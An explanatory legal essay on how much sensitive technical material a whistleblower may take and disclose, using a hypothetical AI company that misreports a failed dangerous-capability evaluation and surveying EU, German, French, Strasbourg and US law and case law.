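# How much sensitive technical material whistleblowers may take and disclose

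## What is minimum-necessary disclosure, and why is it hard to apply to AI?

Minimum-necessary disclosure is the principle that a person who shares confidential information for a good reason should share no more than that reason requires. An explicit version applies to American hospitals and similar bodies, which must take reasonable steps to limit the patient information they use, request or disclose to the minimum needed for their purpose, according to *Minimum Necessary Requirement* from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

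Whistleblower law applies the same idea to a less orderly situation. A whistleblower is an employee or other insider who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organization, and the proof is usually in documents that the organization wants to keep private. Many whistleblower rules, including the European Union's 2019 directive, protect a report only to the extent that it was necessary, or reasonably seemed necessary, to reveal the wrongdoing.

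In a hypothetical case, an AI company runs a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of how much a new model would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The model fails, but the company announces that it passed. An employee knows both facts and can open five things from a work computer: the evaluation report, the internal messages about it, the test transcripts, the evaluation code, and the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The employee wants to tell a regulator and has to decide how much of this material to copy and send.

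Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, used a very similar story to ask whether American law would protect such an employee. They doubted it, because a company that releases a dangerous model and misdescribes its tests may not have broken any clear law. California has since enacted SB 53, which covers some reports of catastrophic risk. Federal bills on AI whistleblowing were still pending in August 2026, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. How much material the employee may take is a separate problem, because a law can protect the act of reporting and still leave the employee exposed to legal action over the files that went with the report.

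### Retaliation, nondisclosure agreements and trade secrets

Retaliation means dismissing or otherwise punishing someone for making a report. Where a law forbids it, the employee can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or the job back, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), or Tshwane Principles, are recommendations to states about government staff who reveal wrongdoing. Their list of forbidden reprisals includes reprimands, demotion, transfer, attacks on a person's reputation, and threats. They cover immunity from prosecution and from civil claims separately, which matters because an employee could keep the job and still face a lawsuit over the documents.

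In a nondisclosure agreement, an employee promises to keep the employer's information confidential. A non-disparagement agreement bars criticism of the employer, even criticism based on public facts. In 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI had pressured departing employees to sign both or lose equity they had already earned. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused with nearly $2 million at stake, and the company backed down after the coverage. Courts sometimes decline to enforce these contracts against whistleblowers, but LawAI points out that the contracts can still deter people, since few can predict what a court would do.

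A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers technical information of every type, including methods and code, in whatever form the owner stores it. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, includes facts that an employee has only memorized, provided they meet the rest of the definition. So an employee who copies nothing but explains an unpublished training method to a journalist may still have disclosed a trade secret. Weights fit the definition easily. A message in which a manager admits that a model failed its test fits less well, since a rival could hardly build anything with it, though a nondisclosure agreement would probably still cover it.

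### Taking, keeping and passing on

An employee can acquire, retain or disclose a file, and a rule can treat each act separately. Acquisition means getting or copying the material, retention means keeping it, and disclosure means passing it to someone else, inside or outside the organization.

The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter lists taking a secret, copying or sending it, and possessing it knowing it was obtained without permission as separate ways to commit the crime of trade secret theft. The offender must also intend to benefit someone other than the owner and at least know that the owner will be harmed. The chapter protects some confidential disclosures to officials, but not unlawful access. An employee could therefore be protected for telling a regulator but still liable for breaking into a colleague's folder to get the proof.

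The practical risks differ as well. Reading the evaluation report at work, with permission, adds no new risk. Copying it to a personal laptop creates a second copy outside the company's defences, and keeping that copy for a year while looking for a lawyer gives hackers a year to find it. Disclosure gives the material to someone else, whose security the employee usually cannot check. An employee who downloads the whole evaluation folder and sends the regulator only one page has acquired far more than they disclosed.

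### How rules set the limit

A necessity test protects a disclosure only if the person needed to make it to reveal wrongdoing, or reasonably believed so. The Tshwane Principles contain a clear example. To keep protection, an official who goes to the public must reveal no more than is "reasonably necessary to bring to light the wrongdoing". Under an accompanying note, an official who also discloses irrelevant documents in the process stays protected unless the harm outweighs any public interest in the disclosure. The Principles attach this condition to public disclosures and include no equivalent in their procedures for reports made internally or to an independent oversight body.

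Under a reasonableness test, a court weighs several factors together to decide whether an employee was justified in taking or sharing documents. The Tshwane Principles include a test of this sort as a defence for disclosures that fall outside their main protection. Courts and prosecutors would consider five factors: whether the amount disclosed was necessary, the harm the disclosure risked, the person's grounds for thinking it served the public, any earlier attempt to use the proper procedures, and any emergency. Because the amount is only one factor, an official who revealed somewhat too much could still win on the others.

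Other rules limit the recipient or purpose of a disclosure but not its quantity. The U.S. Code grants immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The wording doesn't limit the number of pages, though an employer could argue that disclosing far more than necessary suggests another purpose.

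Suppose the employee in the invented case sends a regulator the evaluation report and all of the evaluation code. Under a necessity test, the dispute would be about whether the regulator needed the code. Under a reasonableness test, the extra code would count against the employee without necessarily deciding the case. Under a limit on recipients, the employee's choice of a regulator over a newspaper would matter most. Actual laws often mix these approaches.

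### What each AI artifact gives away

AI artifacts, meaning the records and products of AI development, range from a line of chat to the model itself, and what an outsider could do with them varies just as widely.

Most internal messages would be useless to a competitor, but a few would be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied how AI companies can protect their methods in the RAND Corporation report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They note that some techniques, such as a new prompt format or a tuning trick, fit into a few sentences, and they see no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to guard. People at their expert workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, central to today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. An employee who forwards a long thread about the failed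 evaluation may disclose a valuable technique without noticing.

The evaluation report describes what the testers tried and how the model scored. A competitor could use it to learn the model's strengths and weaknesses, but misuse is the greater worry. LawAI warns that publicly disclosing information about dangerous capabilities could make it easier for criminals or foreign powers to replicate them. Transcripts pose more of this risk than the report does, because the transcript of a failed test may contain the attack plan itself and the prompts that got past the model's safeguards.

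Evaluation code contains the test tasks, which become much less useful once a developer can train a model on them. It often also contains scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count scaffolding, prompting and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) among the methods cheap enough for a small team to strengthen publicly available models. So the code behind a safety test can also help someone make another developer's model more capable.

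An employee might need records of users' conversations to show that a released model was harming people, but disclosing them would expose the private affairs of users who have no part in the dispute and whom nobody has asked for consent.

Training code and research documents contain the know-how for building models. According to figures in the RAND study, improvements in method halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a good method can be worth a large amount of hardware. A thief can reuse it for one model after another, but also needs chips, data and skilled engineers. Without them, the thief may only be able to sell the method.

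Model weights need no such follow-up research, because anyone with the file can run the model at once on suitable hardware and fine-tune it for new purposes. Studying the weights closely can also reveal some of the methods behind them. No one can recall a copy once it is out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights pose similar risks to weights that companies publish on purpose, but potentially without any of the mitigations, because a thief has no reputation to protect or legal duties to meet. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the commercial value of weights at potentially billions of dollars.

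In the known case of insider theft from an AI company, a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing thousands of pages of documents containing AI trade secrets, including hardware designs and training software, for China's benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025. The fear of leaked weights is therefore based on what a thief could do with them, which is a serious enough reason, and not on any record of whistleblowers leaking them.

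### Choosing before anyone has asked

A report with too little detail can be unusable. A regulator who hears only that "the company lied about a safety test" does not know which model or test was involved, or whom to question. But including too much can spread secrets, hazards or personal data further than the original wrong would have. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says that insiders are probably the only route by which regulators and the public could learn whether a company applies its voluntary safety standards, but also that executives have reason to fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. According to Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have used this fear as an argument in lobbying against laws with whistleblower protections.

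LawAI states the companies' argument most clearly. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's weights by hiring away an employee who had access to them, and developers would have less reason to pay for research. This is a good argument against a law with no limits, but a much weaker one against a law that protects only reports to officials or within the company. Bullock and Arnold describe the danger-reporting protection in the main federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as limited in this way. The argument barely applies to a summary of test results, because a rival could build very little from one.

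Timing makes it harder for a whistleblower than for a hospital to judge what is necessary. When a public official asks a hospital for records and states that the request covers the minimum necessary, HHS allows the hospital to rely on that statement if doing so is reasonable. The employee with the failed evaluation has no such request to rely on, and has to choose what to take before any investigator has seen the case and without knowing how the company will respond. The evaluation report is enough if the company admits the failure, but if it replies that the test was faulty, the transcripts and perhaps the code become central evidence. By then the company may have cut off the employee's access, and a court that later asks what was necessary will know how the company responded.

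The right amount also depends on the recipient's powers. An agency that can compel a company to produce documents may need only a statement of what evidence exists and where to find it. A journalist has no such power and may need the evidence itself. The Tshwane Principles are consistent with this, since they would excuse whistleblowers from producing supporting evidence and also give oversight bodies the power to demand records and sworn testimony. A body without those powers cannot compel the company to supply evidence that the employee leaves out.

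Clear procedures would reduce some of the guesswork. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that clarity about how to report safely can both serve accountability and limit the exposure of trade secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states might check one another's compliance with a treaty, makes a more specific proposal. The inspectors and the party under inspection would agree beforehand on the limits of protected whistleblowing. Employees could give high-level descriptions of a suspected violation and leads for investigators, but could not transfer models, data or code except through technology that keeps them confidential. Under such a rule, the employee in the invented case could describe the failed evaluation, name the people who ran it and say where the report is stored, but would have to leave behind the weights, the code and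 quite possibly the report. If the company deleted the report before the inspectors arrived, they would have to start from the employee's account.

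## When do European rules treat taking and disclosing information as necessary?

Employees in Europe can draw on two bodies of law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law, and contains a necessity test. The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, and its court in Strasbourg, which is not an EU body, weighs several factors to decide whether a state has wrongly punished a whistleblower. A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, so an employee will usually rely on a national version of the Directive, such as the German or French one.

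### What the reporter had reason to believe

Article 6 of the Directive sets some conditions that a reporter must meet before necessity is considered. The reporter must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that it concerned a breach within the Directive's scope, which includes areas such as product safety, public health, consumer protection and network security. The reporter must also have reported internally, reported to a designated authority or, in some circumstances, made the information public. National rules on classified information stay in force, which could matter if a government agency helped to run a test.

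Article 21(2) then removes liability of any kind for the disclosure if the reporter had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was "necessary for revealing a breach". An employee who misjudges what the regulator needed can therefore keep the protection, but a court can deny it if the belief, however sincere, had no reasonable basis.

This rule protects an employee who sends detailed evidence because they reasonably expect a denial, even if the company then admits everything. The company also cannot use a nondisclosure agreement to avoid the rule, because Article 24 prevents any contract from waiving the Directive's protections.

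The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the directive's articles, are less consistent. Recital 91 uses the same belief standard as Article 21(2), but Recitals 97 and 98, on lawsuits and trade secrets, require that the disclosure *was* necessary, without mentioning belief. A company suing a former employee would presumably quote those two. The articles should prevail, because a recital can help a court interpret a directive but cannot override its provisions, and Article 21(7) expressly applies the belief standard to court proceedings.

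The word "revealing" is harder to interpret, though it seems to cover more than a description of the breach. An employee can reveal in one sentence that a company lied about a test, and the authority can ask for further information later, as Articles 12 and 13 anticipate. But recital 92 gives immunity to people who copy documents or remove them from the premises, which would have little point if a description were always enough. The Directive's definition of "information on breaches" also includes attempts to conceal them, so a message about hiding a bad result is part of what an employee may reveal, as well as proof of it.

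### The whole report or each item

The text suggests, but does not settle, that the test applies to each item of information. Article 21(2) ties the belief to the particular information disclosed, and recital 91 withholds protection from "superfluous information" that the person had no reasonable grounds to include. A court would struggle to identify the superfluous part without reviewing each item. On this reading, an employee who sends nine relevant files and one irrelevant file risks liability only for the irrelevant one.

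The employer could still use the tenth file as a pretext for dismissal, but Article 21(5) makes that harder. Once the employee shows that they made a report and suffered a detriment, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds".

The Directive refers to information rather than documents and has no rule on redaction, so it doesn't settle when an employee may disclose a whole file that is only partly relevant. A forty-page test report might contain two pages on the failure and a long appendix on the company's methods. The employee has an arguable reason to send the whole report if removing the appendix would cast doubt on its authenticity, but a much weaker one if the methods were in a separate attachment that could have been left out.

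### Obtaining the material

Under a separate rule in Article 21(3), a reporter incurs no liability for obtaining the information they report, unless obtaining it was a "self-standing criminal offence", in which case national criminal law applies. Under Recital 92, for example, a reporter should not face civil, administrative or employment liability for reading a co-worker's emails, opening files outside their normal work, photographing the premises or entering areas they do not usually visit. Hacking and physical trespass remain punishable as crimes. Even then, the recital preserves the defence in Article 21(7), so an employee convicted of hacking could apparently still resist a civil claim over the disclosure itself.

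The Directive does not define a self-standing offence, which is probably the largest gap in its protection for acquisition. If a country treats copying an employer's files as theft, a prosecutor could argue that the exception for such offences covers almost every case. The best answer is again recital 92, which grants immunity for copying documents that the person can lawfully access, even in breach of a contract that makes them the employer's property.

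Article 21(3) protects employees only for acquiring information that they go on to report. Article 21(4) leaves liability for unnecessary acts to other law, and under recital 92, national courts should then consider whether the act was necessary and proportionate in relation to the report. So an employee who downloads a whole folder as a precaution and sends one page has clear protection for acquiring that page, but would have to argue that copying the rest was necessary and proportionate.

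### Lawsuits and trade secrets

Companies can also respond to a report by suing. Article 21(7) gives the reporter a defence to claims for defamation, breach of copyright, breach of secrecy, disclosure of trade secrets and several other wrongs. Under recital 97, the company has to prove that the reporter did not meet the Directive's conditions. For the necessity condition, it would have to show that the reporter lacked reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary, which is difficult if the files have any plausible connection to the breach.

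A disclosure of trade secrets that meets these conditions also counts as lawful under the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, but Article 16(4) of the whistleblower Directive forbids authorities from using or disclosing the secrets beyond what proper follow-up requires. This partly addresses the companies' worry about rivals, at least for reports to regulators, though an agency's servers could still be breached despite its legal duty of confidence.

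Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive has its own exception. A court must dismiss a trade secret claim if the person acquired, used or disclosed the secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, and acted to protect the general public interest. The exception depends on the person's purpose, and the text sets no express limit on quantity. "Misconduct" and "wrongdoing" are also broader than a breach of the listed EU rules. Recital 98 of the whistleblower Directive keeps this exception available for disclosures outside that Directive's scope, so the exception could help an employee whose company misled the public without breaking a listed rule. But it defeats only claims under trade secret law and does not prevent the employee from being fired or prosecuted. A court might also treat the taking or disclosure of many irrelevant secrets as evidence that the person had another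 purpose.

### Going public

Article 15 protects a person who goes public after reporting to an authority, with or without an internal report first, if nobody has taken appropriate action in time. Authorities normally have three months to respond, or six in justified cases. It also protects a person who goes public directly if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that going to the authority would bring retaliation or achieve little. The Directive's examples include a risk of irreversible damage, evidence that may be destroyed, and an authority colluding with the wrongdoer. These conditions do not apply where national law separately protects people who give information directly to the press.

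Publication must also pass the necessity test in Article 21(2). The test has the same wording for every recipient, but what counts as necessary may differ between them. An expert at an agency might have to read the dangerous instructions that a model produced in order to judge how serious they are, while newspaper readers can understand that the model failed without seeing them.

Article 21(2) does not mention harm. A transcript could be both the best evidence of a breach and dangerous to publish, but the article does not provide for a court to weigh its value as evidence against the danger. A court could still reach a sensible result by finding that publishing the dangerous passages was unnecessary because a summary would have revealed the same breach. That reasoning would not work if the dangerous passages were the only convincing proof.

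Suppose the employee in the invented case works in an EU country and writes to a designated authority, and the false announcement is a breach within the Directive's scope, perhaps through the AI Act's link to the Directive. The evaluation report and the internal messages would pass Article 21(2) without much difficulty, because together they show that the model failed and the company lied about it. The transcripts would probably pass if the employee had reason to expect the company to call the test faulty. The employee would need a better reason to disclose the evaluation code, such as a suspicion that someone had altered the scoring. The weights would almost certainly count as superfluous, since a regulator can establish that the company lied without a copy of the model. The employee could open all five at work, so Article 21(3) should cover copying whatever the report properly included,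 unless the country treats the copying itself as a crime.

### How Germany and France worded the test

Member states had until December 2021 to put the Directive into national law. They may give whistleblowers more protection than the Directive requires, but not less.

Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 follows the Directive closely. Section 35 excludes liability for acquiring information unless the acquisition was a self-standing criminal offence. It also excludes liability for passing the information on if the person had sufficient reason to believe that doing so was necessary to uncover a breach. Section 6 applies the same condition to trade secrets.

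France used different wording when it amended its 2016 anti-corruption law, Sapin II, in 2022. Whistleblowers are exempt from civil liability if they had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing *all* of the information was necessary to safeguard the interests at stake. Read strictly, this could mean that a whistleblower who discloses one unnecessary file loses civil protection for the whole report, although a French court that followed the Directive would have reason to limit the loss to that file.

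Article 122-9 of the French Penal Code requires that the disclosure of a legally protected secret be necessary and proportionate, and makes no reference to what the person believed. It also excuses a whistleblower who takes documents containing information that they learned lawfully. French criminal law is therefore stricter than German law about what an employee may reveal, but more lenient about taking documents.

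The European Commission was due to report on how these national laws work by 17 December 2025, but its evaluation was still under way in 2026, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937*. The Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, gathered evidence for the evaluation from 84 organizations, mostly during in-person or virtual visits to Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania in February and March 2026. Forty organizations completed its questionnaire, and 26 of those had worked on cases that arose after the national laws took effect. They most often mentioned employment matters such as workplace safety, so their experience is of limited use for judging how the test would apply to code or model files. The Committee also asked how the Directive fits with professional secrecy,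 a central problem in the leading Strasbourg case.

### The Strasbourg criteria

In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the Strasbourg court ruled in favour of a press officer at the Moldovan Prosecutor General's Office. He had lost his job after giving a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case. The judges considered six criteria:

- whether the person had other channels for the disclosure;
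- the public interest in the information;
- whether the information was authentic;
- the harm to the employer;
- whether the person acted in good faith;
- how severe the punishment was.

The amount of material is not one of the European Court of Human Rights' criteria, and it matters only as part of the balance between public interest and harm. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Court confirmed that the criteria have no fixed order or ranking, and that a court should examine each one and then assess them together. The Court therefore applies a reasonableness test, whereas the Directive sets a single condition.

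The requirement of authenticity can conflict with the aim of taking as little as possible. Whistleblowers must check their information as far as circumstances allow, though they can keep their protection if it later proves wrong. In an earlier Portuguese case, the Court did not accept that a person who relied on a rumour and had no evidence had acted in good faith. An employee may therefore have to read much more than they pass on.

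### The sixteen documents in Halet

The case began at the Luxembourg office of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which obtained advance tax rulings from the authorities for multinational clients. In October 2010, the day before he left the firm, an auditor, A.D., copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents, including 538 folders of tax rulings. He gave the folders to a television journalist the following summer.

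After the journalist's programme aired in 2012, another PwC employee, Raphaël Halet, offered him more documents. Halet shared fourteen corporate tax returns and two letters by attaching them to draft emails in an account that both men could open. The journalist used some of them in a second programme, and in 2014 an association of journalists published all sixteen online, along with A.D.'s rulings, in the affair that became known as LuxLeaks.

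A Luxembourg court convicted both men of theft from their employer, fraudulent access to a computer system and breach of professional secrecy, among other offences. The Court of Appeal accepted that Halet's documents were authentic, that he had acted in good faith and that going to the media was the only realistic option. It still refused him a whistleblower's defence and fined him €1,000. He had chosen the companies because they were famous, not because their returns would help explain the rulings the journalist already had. The court considered that the returns contained nothing "essential, new and previously unknown" and that the harm to PwC therefore outweighed the public interest in them.

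The European Court of Human Rights disagreed by twelve votes to five. It reasoned that public debates continue over time and that a whistleblower may have to raise the alarm more than once before anyone acts. Any taxpayer can understand a tax return, whereas the legal structures behind the rulings are hard for non-specialists to follow. The returns were also more useful as illustrations because the companies were well known. An employee can therefore be justified in disclosing a document because it confirms or clarifies what the public already knows.

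The judges also found that the Luxembourg court had considered only the harm to PwC, without assessing how large it was. They said it should also have considered the interests of PwC's clients, the public interest in preventing theft and the value of professional secrecy. PwC had suffered some harm to its reputation, but no lasting damage seemed to have been established. The judges concluded that the public interest in the returns outweighed all of these harms combined, and that the conviction was disproportionate even though the fine was small.

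Although this wider view of harm did not weaken Halet's case, it could weaken the case of an employee who published a transcript containing attack instructions. A court following the Strasbourg approach could count the danger to the public as well as the company's losses, whereas the wording of Article 21(2) makes no provision for such hazards.

Four of the dissenting judges objected that the majority had made the criteria too vague by accepting that whistleblowing can cover lawful conduct that merely sparks a debate about whether it harms the public interest. They argued that almost anything could fit that description, including a politician's health or bank balance, and that neither whistleblowers nor prosecutors could predict the outcome. They added that the Court did not need to go so far, because the practices Halet exposed already counted as reprehensible. Their complaint about predictability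 is serious, since Halet handed over the documents in 2012 and learned only in 2023 that Luxembourg should not have punished him for it.

In A.D.'s case, the Luxembourg courts had to decide whether protection for disclosing documents also covered copying them. The Court of Appeal at first excused him for giving the rulings to the journalist but not for copying them, because he did not yet intend to publish them when he copied them. The country's highest court overturned that decision in 2018, holding that whistleblower protection must in principle cover all the offences involved, since it would otherwise be ineffective. The lower court then acquitted him of every offence connected with the rulings he had handed over. His conviction for taking internal training documents on the same occasion remained because that part of the earlier judgment had become final, but the court suspended the sentencing.

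Luxembourg's courts thus convicted Halet, who had passed on sixteen documents, but excused a man who had passed on hundreds of folders. The prosecutor had pointed out the difference in number, but the courts ruled against Halet because his documents seemed to add little.

### When a court separates the break-in from the report

A 2006 English case took the opposite approach to the link between obtaining information and reporting it. It concerned the Employment Rights Act 1996, which is not based on the Directive. Michael Evans, an IT teacher at Bolton School, thought that pupils could break into the staff network. To show this, he used a pupil's computer to disable some of the network's service accounts, according to Daniel Barnett Employment Law's *When is disclosure not disclosure* (2006). The school gave him a formal warning, and he resigned and brought a claim.

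An employment tribunal found in his favour, treating the break-in as part of his disclosure that the school was failing to protect data. It held him one quarter to blame, partly because he had involved an outsider in decrypting passwords. The Employment Appeal Tribunal reversed the decision on the break-in, holding that the school had disciplined him for disrupting its network without authority. Lord Justice Sedley allowed a further appeal in the Court of Appeal's *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), noting that Evans had had permission to test the system. He added that employers who dismiss whistleblowers will nearly always believe they are punishing misconduct, which could call the purpose of the whole law into question.

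The full appeal in *Bolton School v Evans* failed that November. In the final ruling, the judges gave "disclosure" its ordinary meaning, which did not include hacking into a network to show that it was insecure. They held that the school had warned Evans for irresponsible conduct, not for telling it about the insecurity. Evans might have struggled to win protection under the Directive too. Article 21(3) protects people who obtain information, but he had also disabled accounts, and the recital lists hacking as an example of a crime that remains punishable.

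English courts have since applied the same distinction to how a person makes a report. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), a bank dismissed its head of financial audit after she raised concerns about a legal agreement and questioned the legal awareness of the colleague responsible for it. The tribunal found that the main reason for the dismissal was her criticism of the colleague, not her disclosures. The Court of Appeal upheld that finding even though her conduct was objectively reasonable (Fuller, Larter and Wigan, *Whistleblowing*, 2022). She lost her whistleblowing claim over the dismissal, although the tribunal had found the dismissal unfair on ordinary grounds.

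An AI company could use the same reasoning about files. It could accept that an employee was free to report a failed test, but argue that it dismissed them for copying evaluation code to a private laptop and would have done so whatever they reported. Under the English approach, that argument succeeds if the tribunal accepts that the copying was the real reason. Under the Directive, the company would have to prove its reason. It also could not rely on the copying if the employee had reported the code with good grounds for thinking that doing so was necessary and had committed no separate crime to get it.

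## When do United States courts excuse employees who take documents?

American law has no general rule like Article 21 of the EU Directive. Protection depends on which statute covers the employee's report, and the statutes in the leading cases forbid retaliation without specifying whether an employee may copy files. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination at work, protects employees who oppose discrimination or take part in a case about it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers fraud at publicly traded companies, protects "any lawful act" of giving information about certain violations to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Judges have had to decide whether copying a confidential file counts as opposing discrimination or as a lawful act.

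An employee can be fired, sued for breach of a confidentiality agreement and prosecuted for the same act of copying, and different rules govern each. Each federal appeals court covers a group of states and is not bound by the others' rulings, while state courts interpret their own states' discrimination laws. Source code was not central to any of the leading rulings, though one concerned a large collection of technical files.

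### Six factors for a fired employee

Kathleen Niswander adjusted claims for the Cincinnati Insurance Company from her home. In 2003 she joined a class action alleging that the company discriminated against women, including in pay, and she came to believe that her supervisor was punishing her for it. When her lawyers asked for anything "even remotely helpful", she sent them emails about her performance and papers from policyholders' claim files. The claim files contained no evidence of retaliation, but they reminded her of incidents she considered retaliatory. The company received the papers during discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, and fired her for breaching its privacy policy.

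Her case went to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, which had never ruled on the question. Judge Ronald Gilman, writing for the court in *Niswander v. The Cincinnati Insurance Company* (2008), held that handing over the documents had to be reasonable in the circumstances. He listed six factors:

- how the employee obtained the documents;
- who received them;
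- what they contained, including how confidential they were and how relevant to the employee's claim;
- why the employee handed them over, and whether it was in response to a discovery request;
- the scope of the employer's privacy policy;
- whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

Niswander lost. She had the files through her job and gave them only to her lawyers, but these facts helped her little because she had searched the files for evidence instead of coming across it. She admitted that nothing she sent supported the pay claim, and she could have written notes of the incidents without sending any policyholder's details. Gilman added that the analysis would have been different if the documents had reasonably supported that claim, or if she had reasonably believed that they did. This is close to the Directive's belief standard, but it concerns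 relevance rather than necessity.

The company had also sued Niswander for conversion, meaning wrongful use of its property. The trial court rejected that claim and the company did not appeal, so she owed no damages for the documents, although she had lost her job.

### Taking a document and using it

Joyce Quinlan was a human resources executive at Curtiss-Wright when the company promoted a less experienced man over her. Without telling her lawyers, she searched personnel files she had access to through her job and copied more than 1,800 pages to give them. Some pages contained colleagues' Social Security numbers and salaries. After she sued for discrimination, the chief executive gave her an appraisal of the man as part of her normal work. It listed several areas where the man needed to improve. She copied it too, and her lawyers used it to question him under oath. The company fired her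 and called the copying theft.

In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp* (2010), a majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Hoens, expanded the Niswander test into seven factors. *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers With Little Protection* (2010), by the law firm Proskauer, summarises them. The court kept the questions about how the employee got the document, who received it, what it contained and what company policy said. It added whether use of the document unduly disrupted the business, and why the employee copied it instead of requesting it in discovery. If the company would probably have discarded the document, that favours the employee. The last factor is how the decision would affect the aims of discrimination law and the balance of rights between employers and employees.

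The trial judge had told the jury that Curtiss-Wright could lawfully fire Quinlan for taking the documents, but not for her lawyers' use of the appraisal in her case. The jury found for Quinlan and awarded her millions of dollars. The Supreme Court accepted the judge's distinction and reinstated the verdict by five votes to two. A jury that thought the company had fired her for copying the 1,800 pages would have had to reject her retaliation claim, so the ruling does not give employees permission to do such copying.

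Employers have reason to find the distinction between taking a document and using it impractical. The law firm Proskauer objected that once an employee's lawyers have used a document, disciplining the employee for taking it becomes extremely risky. But the employee's protection depends on how a jury later views the employer's motive, which the employee cannot predict when deciding what to copy.

### When the employer sues over the files

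Mary Cafasso was chief scientist at General Dynamics C4 Systems, a military technology company. She believed the company was hiding new inventions from the government, which had a contractual right to use them. After learning that she would lose her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of company data to prepare a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. The company claimed that she had broken her confidentiality agreement.

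She had chosen the files by their names, without opening any. If something seemed relevant, she testified, "I just grabbed the whole folder." The tens of thousands of pages included confidential communications with lawyers, other contractors' trade secrets and a patent application that the Patent Office had placed under a secrecy order.

Cafasso asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to recognize an exception to confidentiality agreements for people gathering evidence of fraud. Judge Ronald Gould, in *Mary Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), saw "some merit" in the idea but did not decide whether to adopt it, because no sensible exception would cover copying on this scale. A person relying on such an exception would have to show why removing the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue the claim. Under this necessity test the employee has to justify the taking, whereas under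 the EU Directive the company has to disprove the employee's grounds.

Cafasso could not meet that standard. During the case she had refused even to identify which documents supported her claim, and the court did not accept her contact with government investigators as an excuse. It upheld the judgment against her and an order that she pay some of the company's legal fees. Her fraud suit also failed, despite the amount of data she had taken, because her complaint did not identify a single false claim for payment. Congress later created a federal immunity for trade secrets, but it could have covered at most part of the eleven gigabytes.

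The False Claims Act gives employees a reason to collect evidence. According to The Federal Lawyer (2016), a person who sues must give the government "substantially all material evidence" in their possession, and the complaint typically needs detailed facts before discovery. Some courts have therefore refused to let private contracts interfere with collecting or keeping this evidence. Jay Holland of the law firm Joseph Greenwald & Laake cites *Head v. Kane Co.*, in which a federal court in Washington declined to enforce a contract that would have required a whistleblower to return documents needed at trial.

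A later California case shows what an employee can gain by selecting files carefully. According to the court's summary in *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2020), Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego, reported suspected wrongdoing to the bank's main regulator. The bank dismissed him and sued him over the files he had taken. According to Littler's *Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Disclosures*, he sent files containing customers' Social Security numbers to his mother for safekeeping, opened confidential documents on his girlfriend's computer and deleted hundreds of files from his work laptop. The bank also accused him of disclosing information to help investors who were betting against its shares.

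In an earlier order, *Erhart v BofI* (2017), Judge Bashant granted part of the bank's request to throw out Erhart's defences before trial, but let him keep his whistleblower defence against the claims about taking documents. She relied on his sworn statements, quoted by Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers. Erhart said that each document related to a specific allegation he had already raised with his supervisor and then reported to federal law enforcement, and that he had properly accessed every document in his work as an auditor. According to Courthouse News, the judge also reasoned that if the law lets an employee give documents to the government, the employer cannot sue for damages over the same act.

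The 2017 order left the truth of Erhart's statements to be decided at trial. But he could explain why he took each document, which Cafasso could not do for files she had never opened.

### Documents taken for a federal agency

Matthew Vannoy ran the employee credit card programme at Celanese, a chemicals company. He complained internally that staff were claiming expenses without proper records and that the company was underestimating its taxes as a result. In June 2007 he sent 33 confidential documents to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, which pays rewards for some tips. That November, Celanese discovered that he had emailed a file with the Social Security numbers of 1,600 current and former employees to an account in his partner's name. It suspended him without pay and fired him in January 2008 after he twice refused to take part in its investigation of his complaint.

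An administrative law judge, who hears cases inside a government agency, dismissed Vannoy's retaliation claim without a hearing. The judge held that Sarbanes-Oxley allowed employees to report violations but not to obtain documents illegally. He also noted that some of the data Vannoy had taken never went to the IRS, so copying it had not contributed to the report.

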